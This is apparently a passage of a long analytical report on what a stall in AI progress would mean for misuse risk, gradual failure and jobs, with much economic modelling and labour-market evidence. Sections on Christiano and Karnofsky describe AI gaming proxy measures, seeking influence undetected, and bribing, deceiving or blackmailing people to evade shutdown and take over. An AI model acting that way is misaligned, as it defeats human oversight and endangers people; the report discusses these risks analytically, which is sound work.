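In the first case, a criminal gang could afford a project in six years that only a government or a giant company can afford today. With better chips alone, that would take about 20 years. Recent prices have fallen faster than in either case. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another of thirteenfold. But some of the drop came from price competition, which can't continue indefinitely.

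Open-weight models would spread dangerous abilities further. When a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can block dangerous requests, look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it in private and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't recall the copies. Open-weight models stay behind the best models while those keep improving, but they would probably catch up in a stall. Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and Amodei puts Chinese AI no more than six to twelve months behind American AI. So within a year or so of a stall, anyone with enough chips might be able to run AI about as capable as the best in the world, unless developers stopped publishing their models.

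Without new models, defenders would also lose a head start. Today, a company with a new model can let the makers of important software use it before attackers have anything as good.

### What defenders could do with the time

A stall would also give people years to prepare, and in software security this time might matter more than falling costs. A model of fixed ability can find only a limited number of flaws in a given program. Once the program's developers fix those, attackers with the same model have little left to find. While AI is improving, each new model finds flaws that earlier ones missed, so developers have to keep fixing them. Even in a stall, some systems would stay exposed, such as old hospital equipment that nobody updates, and programmers would keep writing code with new flaws.

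Genewein and colleagues predict that today's AI work will become cheap, but they make an exception for contests between attackers and defenders. As AI gets cheaper, both sides use far more of it, so a $1,000 attack ten years from now may fail against a company that has spent the decade testing its own systems with the same AI.

Biological attacks are harder to defend against than hacking. The human immune system can't be patched like software, and vaccines take months to develop, test and manufacture. Governments could use a stall to stockpile protective equipment and to make companies that sell custom DNA screen their orders, but these measures take years and cost money. A long stall would therefore probably make hacking less dangerous eventually, while the danger from biological weapons could grow for some years first.

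Slower AI progress would also give lawmakers more time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof leave people unprotected. If AI changed more slowly, evidence about its risks would still apply when it arrived. But Carlini fears that people might get used to the harms instead of acting on them.

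### Relying too much on AI

AI with narrow abilities and no goals of its own can still do great damage if enough depends on it. If a single system ran the power grids of several countries, one bug could cause blackouts in all of those countries. Engineers can foresee that danger and keep backups, and enough people mistrust AI to demand them.

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. An AI that could do nothing but locate hidden submarines might take away that ability, and a frightened government might then strike first.

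The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) described a slower kind of failure in *What failure looks like*, which starts from the difference between what people want and what they can measure. A police force wants less crime, for example, but measures reported crime. An AI that learns by trial and error to lower the number of reports might help catch burglars, or it might discourage victims from reporting crimes. As AI gets better at meeting targets, it finds more of these shortcuts.

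At first, people notice when a measure is flawed and choose a better one. Christiano expects this to stop working once AI systems become too complex for people to understand, and he expects people to then gradually lose their influence over society. He also thinks training could produce AI that seeks influence. Such a system would be hard to detect, because doing its job well would be a good way to gain influence until it no longer needed people's approval.

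Christiano's story depends on fairly advanced AI. A commenter on a summary of his post pointed out that even the slow kind of failure involves broadly capable systems that can act on their own. In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that the slow phase might be brief, perhaps a year or two before much more powerful AI arrived. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that this middle state was unstable. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo the damage, while people who could no longer do so would soon lose nearly all control.

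A stall could keep the world for decades in the middle state, where AI is good enough at meeting targets to cause trouble but perhaps not so good that people can no longer check its work. If people could still check it, they could keep correcting the measures, and Shulman's hopeful outcome looks more likely than Christiano's bleak one. If AI became too complex to check before it stalled, the extra time would help much less.

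### Human-level AI in very large numbers

Karnofsky (2022) argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI could overpower humanity without being any smarter than people, because there could be so many copies of it. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, so he estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year. That number is equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more computers.

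In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Together, the copies could do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people, whether or not the model counted as superintelligent.

Karnofsky argues that people might not be able to stop a takeover by switching the computers off, because AI would by then be running much of the economy, and AI systems could bribe, deceive or blackmail people into renting computers for them elsewhere. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of his essay, doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of AI workers that all appeared within about a year, or find uses for them in most industries. It still calls a takeover plausible and says the argument doesn't depend on having so many AI workers.

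The weaker part of the argument is the assumption that all these systems would work together against people. Karnofsky assumes this to show what would follow, and leaves the reasons for it to other essays. The assumption is not absurd, because copies of one model share its flaws. But a stall at the human level would give researchers years to look for those flaws in AI they could study closely, unless the copies had already taken over.

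### Small harms that add up

Weaker AI might also cause a catastrophe through smaller harms that add up. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the "decisive" way, a superintelligence does this suddenly. In the "accumulative" way, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse.

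One thought experiment is set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, constant surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The thought experiment includes no estimate of how likely this scenario is.

AI weaker than superintelligence could do serious harm by weakening several institutions at once. Suppose that any one of three institutions could contain a crisis, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, all three fail in about 1 of every 1,000 crises. If AI-driven fraud, hacking and fake news raise each chance to 30%, all three fail in about 27 of every 1,000. If the institutions also rely on the same AI model, a single flaw could disable them all, so they might fail together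 in as many as 300 of every 1,000.

Karnofsky is less worried about harms like these because civilisation survived two world wars and huge social changes, and he thinks it never came very close to collapse. His disagreement with Kasirzadeh depends largely on how fast people repair the damage. She compares accumulating harm to greenhouse gases, which build up because nature removes them slowly. But a bank that loses money to a new kind of fraud can change its procedures within weeks. Public trust probably recovers much more slowly, so her argument is stronger for fake news and surveillance than for fraud.

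### Does fear of extinction crowd out other harms?

Some critics say talk of AI wiping out humanity distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this charge in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated various risks.

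Reading the items about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, which people rated as more likely than extinction whatever they had read. In the second experiment, readers of the extinction items did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference was just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the larger third experiment.

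This is good evidence that people can worry about both kinds of risk at once. It is little evidence that governments, charities and newspapers can address both, because their money and time are limited. For instance, the 2026 edition of Bengio and colleagues' report concentrates on risks from the most capable AI. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, though it still covers job losses, manipulation and cyberattacks, and refers to a United Nations panel that considers the broader concerns.

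People who mainly fear extinction may have their own reason to talk about smaller harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings about jobs, relationships and mental health raise more concern about AI than warnings about extinction. Carlini likewise recommends starting with nearer dangers, because people find them easier to believe and governments could later extend the same safeguards to the extreme ones. He admits that this plan would fail if AI went from useful to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks. If progress stalled, governments would have years to try it.

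## Why might AI cause lasting unemployment, and why might it not?

Machines have always destroyed particular jobs without leaving people short of work for long. AI could break that pattern if it took over most tasks within a few years and also did the new tasks that usually appear. Even then, in most economists' models, the lasting damage is to wages, and unemployment comes mainly from the time people need to change jobs or from pay that falls too low to be worth accepting.

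### A job is a bundle of tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* applies this idea to a nurse's job. AI can't bathe a patient, but it can help the nurse draft discharge instructions and can order supplies by itself.

When AI takes over a task, employers need fewer people to do it. But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Either way, demand rises for the tasks people still do. AI also creates new tasks, such as checking its decisions about which patients to treat first.

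A technology that cuts costs only slightly can therefore be worse for workers than one that cuts them a lot. If self-checkout tills replace a shop's cashiers but cut its costs by only 1%, prices hardly fall and demand grows little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

### Nine tasks out of ten

Suppose an audit consists of ten tasks that each take an accountant an hour. A hundred accountants, each working 40 hours a week at $50 an hour, complete 400 audits a week at $500 each. AI then learns to do nine of the tasks for almost nothing. The same accountants could now complete 4,000 audits a week, and at the old wage each audit would cost $50.

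If customers want only 1,200 audits at that price, 70 of the accountants lose their jobs. If customers want 4,000, they all keep their jobs. If customers want 8,000, there aren't enough accountants, so the price and their pay both rise. The tenth task has become a bottleneck because no audit can be finished without it and only accountants can do it.

Now suppose AI learns the tenth task as well and does it for $2. No customer will pay an accountant more than $2 for that hour, whatever it was worth the month before. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) shows that when AI suddenly learns the last task a group of workers can do, their wages must drop, because they have no other task to move to. Wages can rise or fall when AI learns the earlier tasks, so an occupation whose pay rises as AI improves isn't necessarily safe.

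### Why earlier machines did not end work

In 1900 about 40% of American workers worked in farming, and now fewer than 2% do. That share shrank by about 3% a year, slowly enough for much of the change to come from farmers' children choosing other jobs. There were plenty of other jobs, since tractors could do very little except farm work. The economist David Autor and his colleagues found that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940.

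AI may affect far more occupations at once. If it did most cognitive tasks, accountants, lawyers and programmers would all be looking for other work at the same time. It could also displace workers much faster. A career lasts about 40 years, so an occupation can shrink by about 2.5% a year through retirement alone, but one that lost half its work in four years would shrink by 16% a year.

New tasks might not help either. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) argues that new jobs mostly recombine old skills. For example, prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, involves deciding what result is wanted, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People could do all of that before chatbots existed. An AI with the same basic skills could do a new job as soon as the job appeared. This is the best reason to doubt that new jobs will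 replace lost ones as they have in the past, but it holds only if AI has all the basic skills, and current models are weak at judging ideas and learning on the job.

### Acemoglu's small number

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out the numbers. Tasks that AI could affect make up 20% of the economy, and automating them would be profitable in 23% of cases, so AI affects 4.6% of the economy. It cuts labour costs there by 27%, and labour accounts for 53.5% of the total cost:

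0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

That is a gain of 0.66% over the whole decade. Acemoglu lowered his estimate to about 0.55% because some of the tasks are hard for AI to learn. He was still giving that figure in June 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

Economists generally accept the formula but disagree about its inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used 60%, 50%, 40% and 57% and got 6.8%, ten times as much. Almost half of the difference, on a logarithmic scale, comes from their higher estimate of the share of the economy that AI could affect.

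Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of about 2023. The 27% comes from experiments in which early chatbots helped people write or answer customers, when the best models had time horizons of a few minutes, compared with a working week now. If AI could now affect 40% of the economy and cut labour costs by 40%, the gain would triple to about 2%, which is still modest. For a much larger gain, companies would also have to use AI in far more than 23% of the cases where it could help.

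Acemoglu's argument is stronger on adoption. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), he points out that speech-recognition software was 95% accurate in 1997, yet consumers got almost nothing from it for two decades because of takeovers, poor choices of market and incompatible products. He expects that within ten years AI will be able to replace less than 5% of work entirely. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, saw signs of productivity gains from AI in revised national figures in March 2026, though one revision isn't conclusive.

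### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh ask what happens to wages as automation spreads to nearly everything. Their simulations cover four cases.

| Case | What AI takes over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, at about 2% a year |
| Full automation in 20 years | Everything | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
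| Full automation in five years | Everything | They collapse after about three years |
| A bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | They collapse, then recover from about year nine |

Wages recover in the last case because companies have to build the machines and data centres before these can do the work. At first, AI is capable of many tasks, but there is too little equipment to do them all. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, and some keep doing work that a machine could do, for no more than the machine would cost. As companies build more equipment, machines take over that work completely. The tasks that only people can do then limit output, and wages rise again.

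If some harder tasks always remain, wages in the model keep rising in the long run only if AI takes over those tasks more slowly than the stock of equipment can grow. With Korinek and Suh's illustrative settings, that stock can grow by 18% a year. Wages then rise fastest when AI takes over about 9% of the remaining tasks each year, and they collapse if it takes over more than 18%. No large economy has grown that fast for long, so the real limit is probably lower.

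*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's own institute, applies similar ideas to the American economy in 2030. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) gives the main results. In the modest scenario, GDP is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI and unemployment hardly changes. In the middle scenario, GDP is 8.3% higher and unemployment is 4.6%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher and unemployment is nearly 12%, with almost one in five cognitive workers out of a job.

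In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, but the economy is a third larger, so total labour income stays about the same. That result depends on plenty of investment. According to The State of AI, when Korinek and colleagues assumed capital was scarcer, GDP rose by 21.3% but the average wage ended up 9.2% lower than without AI. Workers could therefore be worse off if AI kept taking over tasks while lenders stopped funding data centres.

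### Will there always be something for people to do?

There will probably still be work for people because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a chip running AI can write 100 contracts or 1,000 letters in an hour, and a person can write one contract or 20 letters. The AI is 100 times as fast at contracts but only 50 times as fast at letters, so it makes sense for the person to write letters and free the chip for contracts.

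The principle doesn't guarantee a decent wage, though. If the chip rents for $3 an hour, 20 letters are worth six cents, so nobody will pay the person more than six cents an hour. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* discusses a common comparison with people finding useful work for ants.

Restrepo models an economy in which AI can do all essential work, including physical work. He divides work into bottlenecks, such as producing energy, and supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which the economy can grow without. Any bottleneck left to people would hold back the rest of the economy, so AI eventually does them all. A worker then earns roughly the cost of the computing needed to replace them. People may keep some supplementary work, but only where they are cheaper than AI. Output grows with the number of chips while wages level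 off, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

But Restrepo finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Workers could in principle move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive economy must pay them as a group at least that much. Goods would also be far cheaper, so even a wage that is low in dollars might buy a lot.

The argument fails if workers need land or energy that the AI economy also uses, because they could no longer afford to recreate the old economy. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that wages and rents together would still rise. But workers who own no land wouldn't receive the rents, and their wages alone could fall. His result also applies only to the total, so the accountants in the example could still lose nearly everything.

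How soon such wages could arrive depends on how much computing it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second for a human brain and 10^21 for all the world's computers, so those computers could replace at most 100,000 people. But current AI uses much less computing than a brain for many tasks, so this estimate probably overstates how safe human labour is.

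### Four different kinds of harm

Neither Restrepo's model nor Korinek and Suh's includes unemployment, because wages fall until everyone has work. In practice, displaced workers need time to find another job. If AI displaces 2% of workers a year and each takes six months to find work, it adds about one percentage point to unemployment. If it displaces 10% a year and each takes a year, it adds about ten points. The higher rate lasts as long as the displacement does, even though each person's unemployment is temporary.

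Minimum wage laws also limit how far wages can fall. If AI does the task someone is best at for $2 an hour and the minimum wage is $7.25, no employer will hire that person to do it. Some of these people would stop looking for work, and official figures would no longer count them as unemployed.

Lower pay can do great harm even when nearly everyone has a job. A shortage of entry-level jobs can also leave unemployment almost unchanged. If AI does the simple tasks that companies used to give beginners, companies can keep their experienced staff and stop hiring beginners, which leaves them short of experienced people later. A fall in labour's share of income is the least reliable sign of harm. If the economy doubled while that share fell from 60% to 40%, workers' total income would still rise by a third.

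### How a stall would change the outcome

If AI stopped at today's level, lasting mass unemployment would be unlikely, because people would keep the tasks AI does badly, and new jobs would be safe if they needed a skill that AI lacked. Companies would still keep replacing workers for years as costs fell and managers learned what AI could do.

A stall at human-level AI would be much harder on office workers, many of whom would have to move into care, construction or repair. Korinek and colleagues find that workers in non-cognitive jobs gain on average, because demand for their work rises as the economy gets richer, although an influx of former office workers could hold their pay down. Of Korinek and Suh's cases, this scenario is closest to the bout of automation, in which wages stay low for years and then recover.

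If robots could also do nearly all physical work before progress stopped, the stall would not protect wages. Restrepo's result requires only AI that can do everything people do and a growing number of chips to run it. It does not require superintelligence, and it even assumes that AI eventually stops getting more efficient. But if AI stopped just short of doing everything people do, with some essential work left, people who could do that work might be very well paid.

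### What could governments do, and what would it cost?

Retraining is the mildest remedy and works only while other jobs exist. Acemoglu would tax labour and capital equally. When labour is taxed more heavily, an employer will prefer a machine that costs $55 to a worker who costs $50 plus $12 in tax, even though the machine uses more resources. He would also subsidise demonstrations of AI that helps workers, tax digital advertising, and create markets in which experts can sell data. Higher taxes on capital have a drawback in Korinek and Suh's model, because building more equipment lets wages recover.

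Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, compares a tax on the tokens AI processes to a carbon tax, because it would discourage companies from automating too much. It would also make useful AI more expensive. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could bring workers large gains but would reduce the economy's output by a growing share. They also consider reserving some jobs for people, such as judge and priest.

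Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggests responding to severe disruption with basic income, public investment funds and ways of sharing company ownership. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the returns. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year. On the figures Brown gives, AI adds about $0.5 trillion to GDP in 2030 in the modest scenario, $2.8 trillion in the middle one and $10.9 trillion in the extreme one, so AI's gains could cover the payments only in the extreme scenario.

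Compensating only cognitive workers for their losses in the extreme scenario would cost about 9% of GDP a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, thinks this exaggerates the problem, because older workers retire and young people choose other careers. That helps over ten years, but Tabarrok admits it does little by 2030. He would also shift taxes from labour to consumption. With labour's share at 45%, a shift worth 5% of GDP would leave workers better off by 2.75% of GDP, but people without jobs would get no tax cut and would pay more for what they buy. He cites American unemployment benefits, which reached about 2.5% of GDP in 2020, as evidence that governments can act quickly. But those benefits were a temporary response to an emergency, and they came to little more than a quarter of the 9% needed here.

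Compensating workers is harder to afford when AI replaces them without making the economy much richer. The State of AI describes another of Korinek and colleagues' variants, in which AI is only moderately capable, companies automate aggressively and capital is scarce. GDP rises by 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would take 84% of the gain.

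## Is AI already costing people their jobs?

AI has not caused mass unemployment so far. It may have made first jobs in some kinds of office work harder for young people to get, but economists disagree about how much AI contributed, because several other things affected the same jobs at about the same time.

### Young workers on American payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for American firms with more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026, updating a version first published in August 2025. It ranks occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up, and divides them into fifths.

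There is no sign of general job losses at these firms. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, their employment rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers therefore held 19% fewer exposed jobs than if those jobs had grown as fast as the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). This gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still widening. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations has grown by about 10% since November 2022.

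The gap comes from hiring, not from firms pushing young people out faster. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and this drop was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in others. Base pay followed a similar trend in both groups of occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on requests to its Claude models, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with it. In occupations where the share of requests to do a task was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew by about 10 percentage points less. For workers over 40, a higher share made almost no difference. AI that replaces beginners would produce this pattern, and it is hard to see why higher interest rates would.

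### What else happened to these jobs

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and companies hire less when borrowing is expensive. In January 2026, Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet argued that higher interest rates fit the timing better than AI does, because job adverts in occupations exposed to AI were already declining in 2022 (Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*).

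Technology companies had also hired too many people during the pandemic. A tax change in 2022 stopped American firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. To test both explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out computer occupations, which changed the result very little, and then technology firms, which made the gap only slightly smaller.

Offshoring is another possible explanation for the gap, since companies can often move jobs abroad if people can do them from home. But the gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

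The table shows how the gap changes when the comparison allows for some of these explanations. It covers workers aged 22 to 25 and gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
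| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap, but the test is weak. Its measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. The timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening after rates levelled off and began to fall.

Remote work may matter more than the table suggests. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts instead of payrolls, and found that the link between AI exposure and employment was much weaker once they controlled for remote work.

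Allowing for education makes the biggest difference. Jobs exposed to AI are mostly graduate jobs, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who are now in their early twenties, so employers might be avoiding new graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may threaten graduate jobs because it is good at what degrees teach, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. After allowing for all three factors, the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant.

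Evidence on people without degrees favours AI as the cause of falling youth employment in exposed jobs, because damage to university education can't easily explain losses among them. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young people fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), whose latest figures run to early 2026, ranks occupations by how much their exposure grew as AI improved. Since early 2023, the number of workers under 30 has fallen by about 9% in the quarter of occupations where exposure grew most and risen by about 3% in the quarter where it grew least. Among young people without a bachelor's degree, the fall in the top quarter was about 15%.

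The pandemic also complicates the choice of starting date. Jobs exposed to AI did unusually well in 2020, when office staff could work from home, and then lost ground. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the most exposed occupations have fallen about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020. About 13 of those points came by November 2022 and only reversed the pandemic boom, while the other 17 came afterwards.

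A general hiring slump could also produce some of the gap. Jobs exposed to AI often require a degree, so many people enter them at 22 or later. The number of 22- to 25-year-olds in these jobs therefore depends heavily on recent hiring, and if every employer cut hiring by the same proportion, these jobs would lose the most young workers. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis argue that young people's trouble in the job market is still mainly due to the business cycle. But the gap also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds, although that sample is smaller.

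### Does the gap exist outside ADP's customers?

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average and have more exposed jobs. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey by the Census Bureau, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The comparable ADP figure was 13.2 points.

The two sources give very similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differ for education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than others. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the answers accounts for part of this difference. Some of the jobs missing from large firms may also have moved to small new firms that the sample leaves out. So the 19% figure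 is probably roughly right for offices in finance, law and consulting, but too high for the whole economy.

Two other official bodies have found a similar pattern. Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported in January 2026 that young workers' employment had dropped in highly exposed occupations. *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper by Tucker (2026), used government records and found that exposed industries hired fewer young people after ChatGPT's release, and that interest rates played only a limited role. Some of that decline may have begun before the release. In Britain, a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that highly exposed firms slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts.

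### Danish firms that use AI and firms that don't

Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a particular employer uses it. ADP's records are anonymous, so nobody can match them with data on which firms use AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) avoided this problem by surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in Denmark in late 2024 and linking their answers to official records of pay and hours. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accounting, software development and teaching.

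They compared how pay changed after November 2022 for people who used chatbots and for people in the same occupation who didn't. Workers whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed, so comparing only current pay would be misleading. Chatbots had no detectable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other tasks.

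Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut their young staff more than other workplaces did. This is the best evidence that something other than AI is behind the decline, because if chatbots were replacing beginners, the workplaces that encouraged them should have cut more.

AI could still be responsible, for two reasons. Firms might have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had started using it. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that this would push their estimates towards zero. The groups were also less different than they sound, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them.

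The bigger limitation is that the Danish records stop in December 2024. The best models then had time horizons of about an hour at most, compared with a working week in November 2026. The ADP gap between the most and least exposed young workers has also grown, from 13 points over 2022–2024 to about 20 by mid-2026. The Danish study shows that two years of chatbots had little effect on jobs, but it provides little evidence about the effect of agents.

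Danish workers who used chatbots were more likely to move to a new occupation, and the pay of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than that of other Danish workers. Chatbots may not explain the faster growth, though, since people often change occupation to earn more.

### The whole workforce

Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and colleagues, working with the Budget Lab at Yale, measured how quickly the mix of occupations across the American economy changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports that the mix changed slightly faster than it did after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's release. The share of workers in jobs highly exposed to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not rise.

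These findings are compatible with the ADP results. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among those exposed young workers removes about six jobs in every thousand, which would hardly show in national totals. Brookings says the method would detect a large disruption but could miss a small one. Unemployment figures by former occupation also leave out graduates who never got a first job.

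### 1.5 million missing office jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say employers are hiring fewer white-collar workers rather than laying them off, which agrees with the ADP results.

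The estimate depends heavily on the trend line. If growth in office jobs was going to slow by a quarter of a percentage point a year after 2019 anyway, more than a third of the gap would disappear. The trend also can't separate the effect of AI from other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom, both of which the researchers mention.

An earlier Burning Glass analysis suggests that AI did not start the decline. Employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, while private employment elsewhere rose 4.1%, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). ChatGPT came out in the same month as the peak, too late for any company to have already replaced its staff with it. These sectors went on producing more with fewer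 people, which could be an effect of AI, but companies that over-hired in 2021 could also have cut staff without producing less. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists over-hiring and streamlining as causes alongside automation.

The November report's figures on job adverts are more specific to AI, and they show a much smaller effect than the headline figure might suggest. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of adverts in industries that use AI widely was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the wider economy barely changed.

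RAISE US exists to help workers adapt to AI, so it has a reason to take job losses seriously. AI companies also support it, with Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among its main partners (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

Companies' own explanations for layoffs are less reliable than any of these studies. Brookings points out that chief executives would rather credit AI for job cuts than admit they hired too many people.

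### Pay and freelance work

If employers were using AI to hold down wages instead of cutting staff, studies of employment would miss it. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found that real wage growth was 6.7% lower after 2023 in occupations where people use Claude a lot, but it detected no effect on employment.

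This is nearly the opposite of the ADP result, and there is reason to doubt it. The effect was largest for service workers, at 24.3%, and absent among top earners, who are more likely to do desk work that AI can do. Pay for low-wage service jobs had risen unusually fast during the labour shortages of 2021 and 2022, so some of the later slowdown may be the end of that surge.

The clearest sign of AI taking work from people comes from freelancing, where clients decide whether to hire someone for each job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of one online platform, on which writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for freelance machine-learning programmers, however, rose by 24%. These effects appeared quickly and in the expected kinds of work, which makes other causes less likely, but freelancers on such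 platforms are a small part of the workforce.

### What AI can do and how much companies use it

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agents' work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

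Suppose a client pays a freelancer $600 for a project. Having an AI try it first costs $20, plus $100 for someone to check the result, and the client still pays the freelancer if the AI fails. The table gives the average cost per project.

| AI success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|
| No AI | $600 |
| 2.5% | $705 |
| 21% | $594 |
| 41.3% | $472 |

In this example, AI cost more than it saved in 2025, roughly broke even with most of the leading models of 2026, and saves more than a fifth with the newest, Fable 5.2. That model came out on 9 November, so none of the employment studies could have captured its effects. Most jobs are also harder to replace than a freelance contract, because they involve much more than a series of self-contained projects.

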